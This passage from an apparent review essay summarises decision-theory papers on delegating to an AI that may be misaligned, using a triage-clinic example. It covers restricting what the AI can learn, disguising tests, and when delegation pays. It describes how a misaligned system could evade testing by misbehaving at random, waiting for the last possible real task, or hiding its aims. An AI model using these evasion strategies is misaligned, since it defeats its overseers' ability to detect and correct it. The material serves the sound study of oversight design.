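Fudenberg and Liang illustrate such a limit with a treatment that helps 4/9 of patients and a user who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8. The user treats only 1/6 of patients and supplies information that can show that a patient is certain to benefit, but can never put a patient's chance of benefiting below 1/3. An aligned AI can then choose patients who all benefit. A misaligned AI can at worst choose a group in which 1/3 benefit and 2/3 don't, so the loss is 1/6 × (2/3 − 1/3), or 1/18.

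| Design | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share everything, treat 4/9 | 4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| Limit the information, treat 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/36 |

The limit on information sets the share at 1/6. If everyone left untreated has a 1/3 chance of benefiting, 1/6 is the largest group that can consist entirely of people who benefit, because 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9.

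The best limits on what the AI can learn are generally lopsided. Where treatment is unlikely to help, the AI should be free to learn who will clearly benefit, but it may need limits on learning who will clearly be harmed. Where treatment is likely to help, the reverse applies. For patients who are probably healthy, for example, the clinic could let its assistant see a test that confirms illness but withhold details that prove someone is well, because a misaligned assistant would use those details to fill its quota of flags with healthy people.

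Fudenberg and Liang also work out which groups of patients a user should rely on the AI for first. In their main model, treatment is worthwhile when it has at least a 50% chance of helping, and the user should start with the groups closest to that figure. In their example, treatment helps 4/9 of patients aged 18–39, 70% of those aged 40–75 and 10% of the oldest. As users become more cautious, they stop relying on the AI for the oldest group first and for the youngest group last. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the threshold moves, to 20% for the triage clinic, and groups are ranked by an adjusted distance from it. But the paper leaves out groups between the threshold and 50%, so it doesn't show where patients like the one with a 30% risk belong in the order.

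The misaligned AI in this model aims for the worst possible outcome for the user. An assistant with a ratio of 2 agrees with the clinic about most patients, so planning for the worst case would give up much of the assistant's value. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. They assume that the AI extracts everything its inputs could reveal, which rules out honest mistakes, and that the user can find inputs with any chosen limits on what they reveal. The second assumption is hard to meet with charts full of free text, because the clinic would need to know in advance how much a doctor's notes could reveal.

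### Hiding which tasks are tests

Testing before deployment achieves little if a misaligned system can recognise the tests and behave well until they are over. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study the case where it can't. In their model, a user watches the system do a task several times in simulation and then decides whether to deploy it. The simulated tasks look just like the real one, and the system remembers nothing from one task to the next.

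A misaligned system that always misbehaves will fail the tests and never be deployed. If it always behaves, it will pass, but it will also do what the user wants in deployment, which, in the model, is worse for it than not being deployed. Its best strategy is therefore to misbehave at random some of the time. The user benefits because the system may expose itself during testing and, if it doesn't, may still behave well once deployed.

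More tests make exposure more likely. Suppose the system's payoff in deployment is 9 if it misbehaves and −1 if it behaves, and the user deploys it only if it passes every test. Chen and colleagues' formula implies that with ten tests the system should behave in about 82% of tasks, and it will pass all ten about 13% of the time. With 100 tests it should behave in about 89% of tasks, but it has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing them all.

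Chen and colleagues prove that a user who commits in advance to a deployment rule can still expose a misaligned system that gets clues about whether it is being tested or deployed, as long as no clue proves it is deployed. If the system can remember earlier tests, the user can make the number of tests random instead. But this works only if the user commits in advance. Otherwise, the system can wait for the last task that could be real and misbehave then, and a user who expects this gains nothing from the tests.

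The aligned system in this model never makes a mistake, so one bad action proves that a system is misaligned. An honest triage assistant that errs in 5% of cases would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 tests without a mistake. The clinic would therefore have to tolerate some errors, and a misaligned assistant could then misbehave at close to the tolerated rate. Hiding the tests would still help, because an assistant that can't tell a test from a real patient can't save its misbehaviour for real patients.

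### Deciding whether to delegate anyway

The clinic may have to decide whether to use the assistant before it knows why the assistant errs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when a user should hand decisions to a system that may have both better information and different values.

Handing over every possible decision requires a great deal of trust. Dorst and colleagues (2021) had already proved that a user who shares the system's values must "totally trust" its beliefs, meaning that whenever the user learns that the system expects some quantity to be at least t, the user must come to expect at least t too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the user and the system might not share values, the user must also come to agree with how the system ranks the available actions after learning what it believes and wants. Neither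 triage assistant meets this condition, because the clinic would overrule both of them about the 30% patient.

Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a clinic without an assistant knows only its patients' average risk. In both clinics below, that average is high enough that the clinic would flag everyone. The table gives the expected cost per patient at a ratio of 4.

| Patients | Clinic flags everyone | Assistant decides |
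|---|---|---|
| Half at 5% risk, half at 60% | 0.675 | 0.3 |
| Half at 25% risk, half at 30% | 0.725 | 1.1 |

The figures in the last column are the same for both triage assistants, so the clinics can decide whether to use them without diagnosing whether either one is misinformed or misaligned. The first clinic should use either assistant, and the second should use neither.

Better information doesn't always make up for different values. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box before choosing for her, but he values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than she does. His choices would be worth 2.33 to her on average if he shared her values, but with his actual values they are worth 1.92, so she should decide for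 herself.

In another example, Bob is risk-averse and charges a $50 fee, and Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire him. But his choices are worth only about $23 to her before the fee, so she would do better to leave the box shut and get zero. Their conclusion comes from a scoring method that counts errors and successes separately, and it doesn't hold if Alice just wants the most money.

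The framework also accounts for a system's reach, meaning the decisions that it can take and the user can't. If the system's worst option is better for the user than the user's own best option, delegating makes sense even to a system that wants to harm the user. Reach can also make delegation much worse, because the system may have harmful options that the user never had.

All these calculations depend on estimates of the system's accuracy and values, and a system that hides its aims can distort those estimates. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that users could learn about the system by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results with their own, though they consider this less suitable as the stakes rise. The method also assumes that the system keeps behaving the same way, whereas Sobel's hostile adviser gives good advice until a lie is worth more to it than its reputation. The clinic could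 therefore learn little from a thousand routine charts about how such an assistant would act when it had much more to gain.
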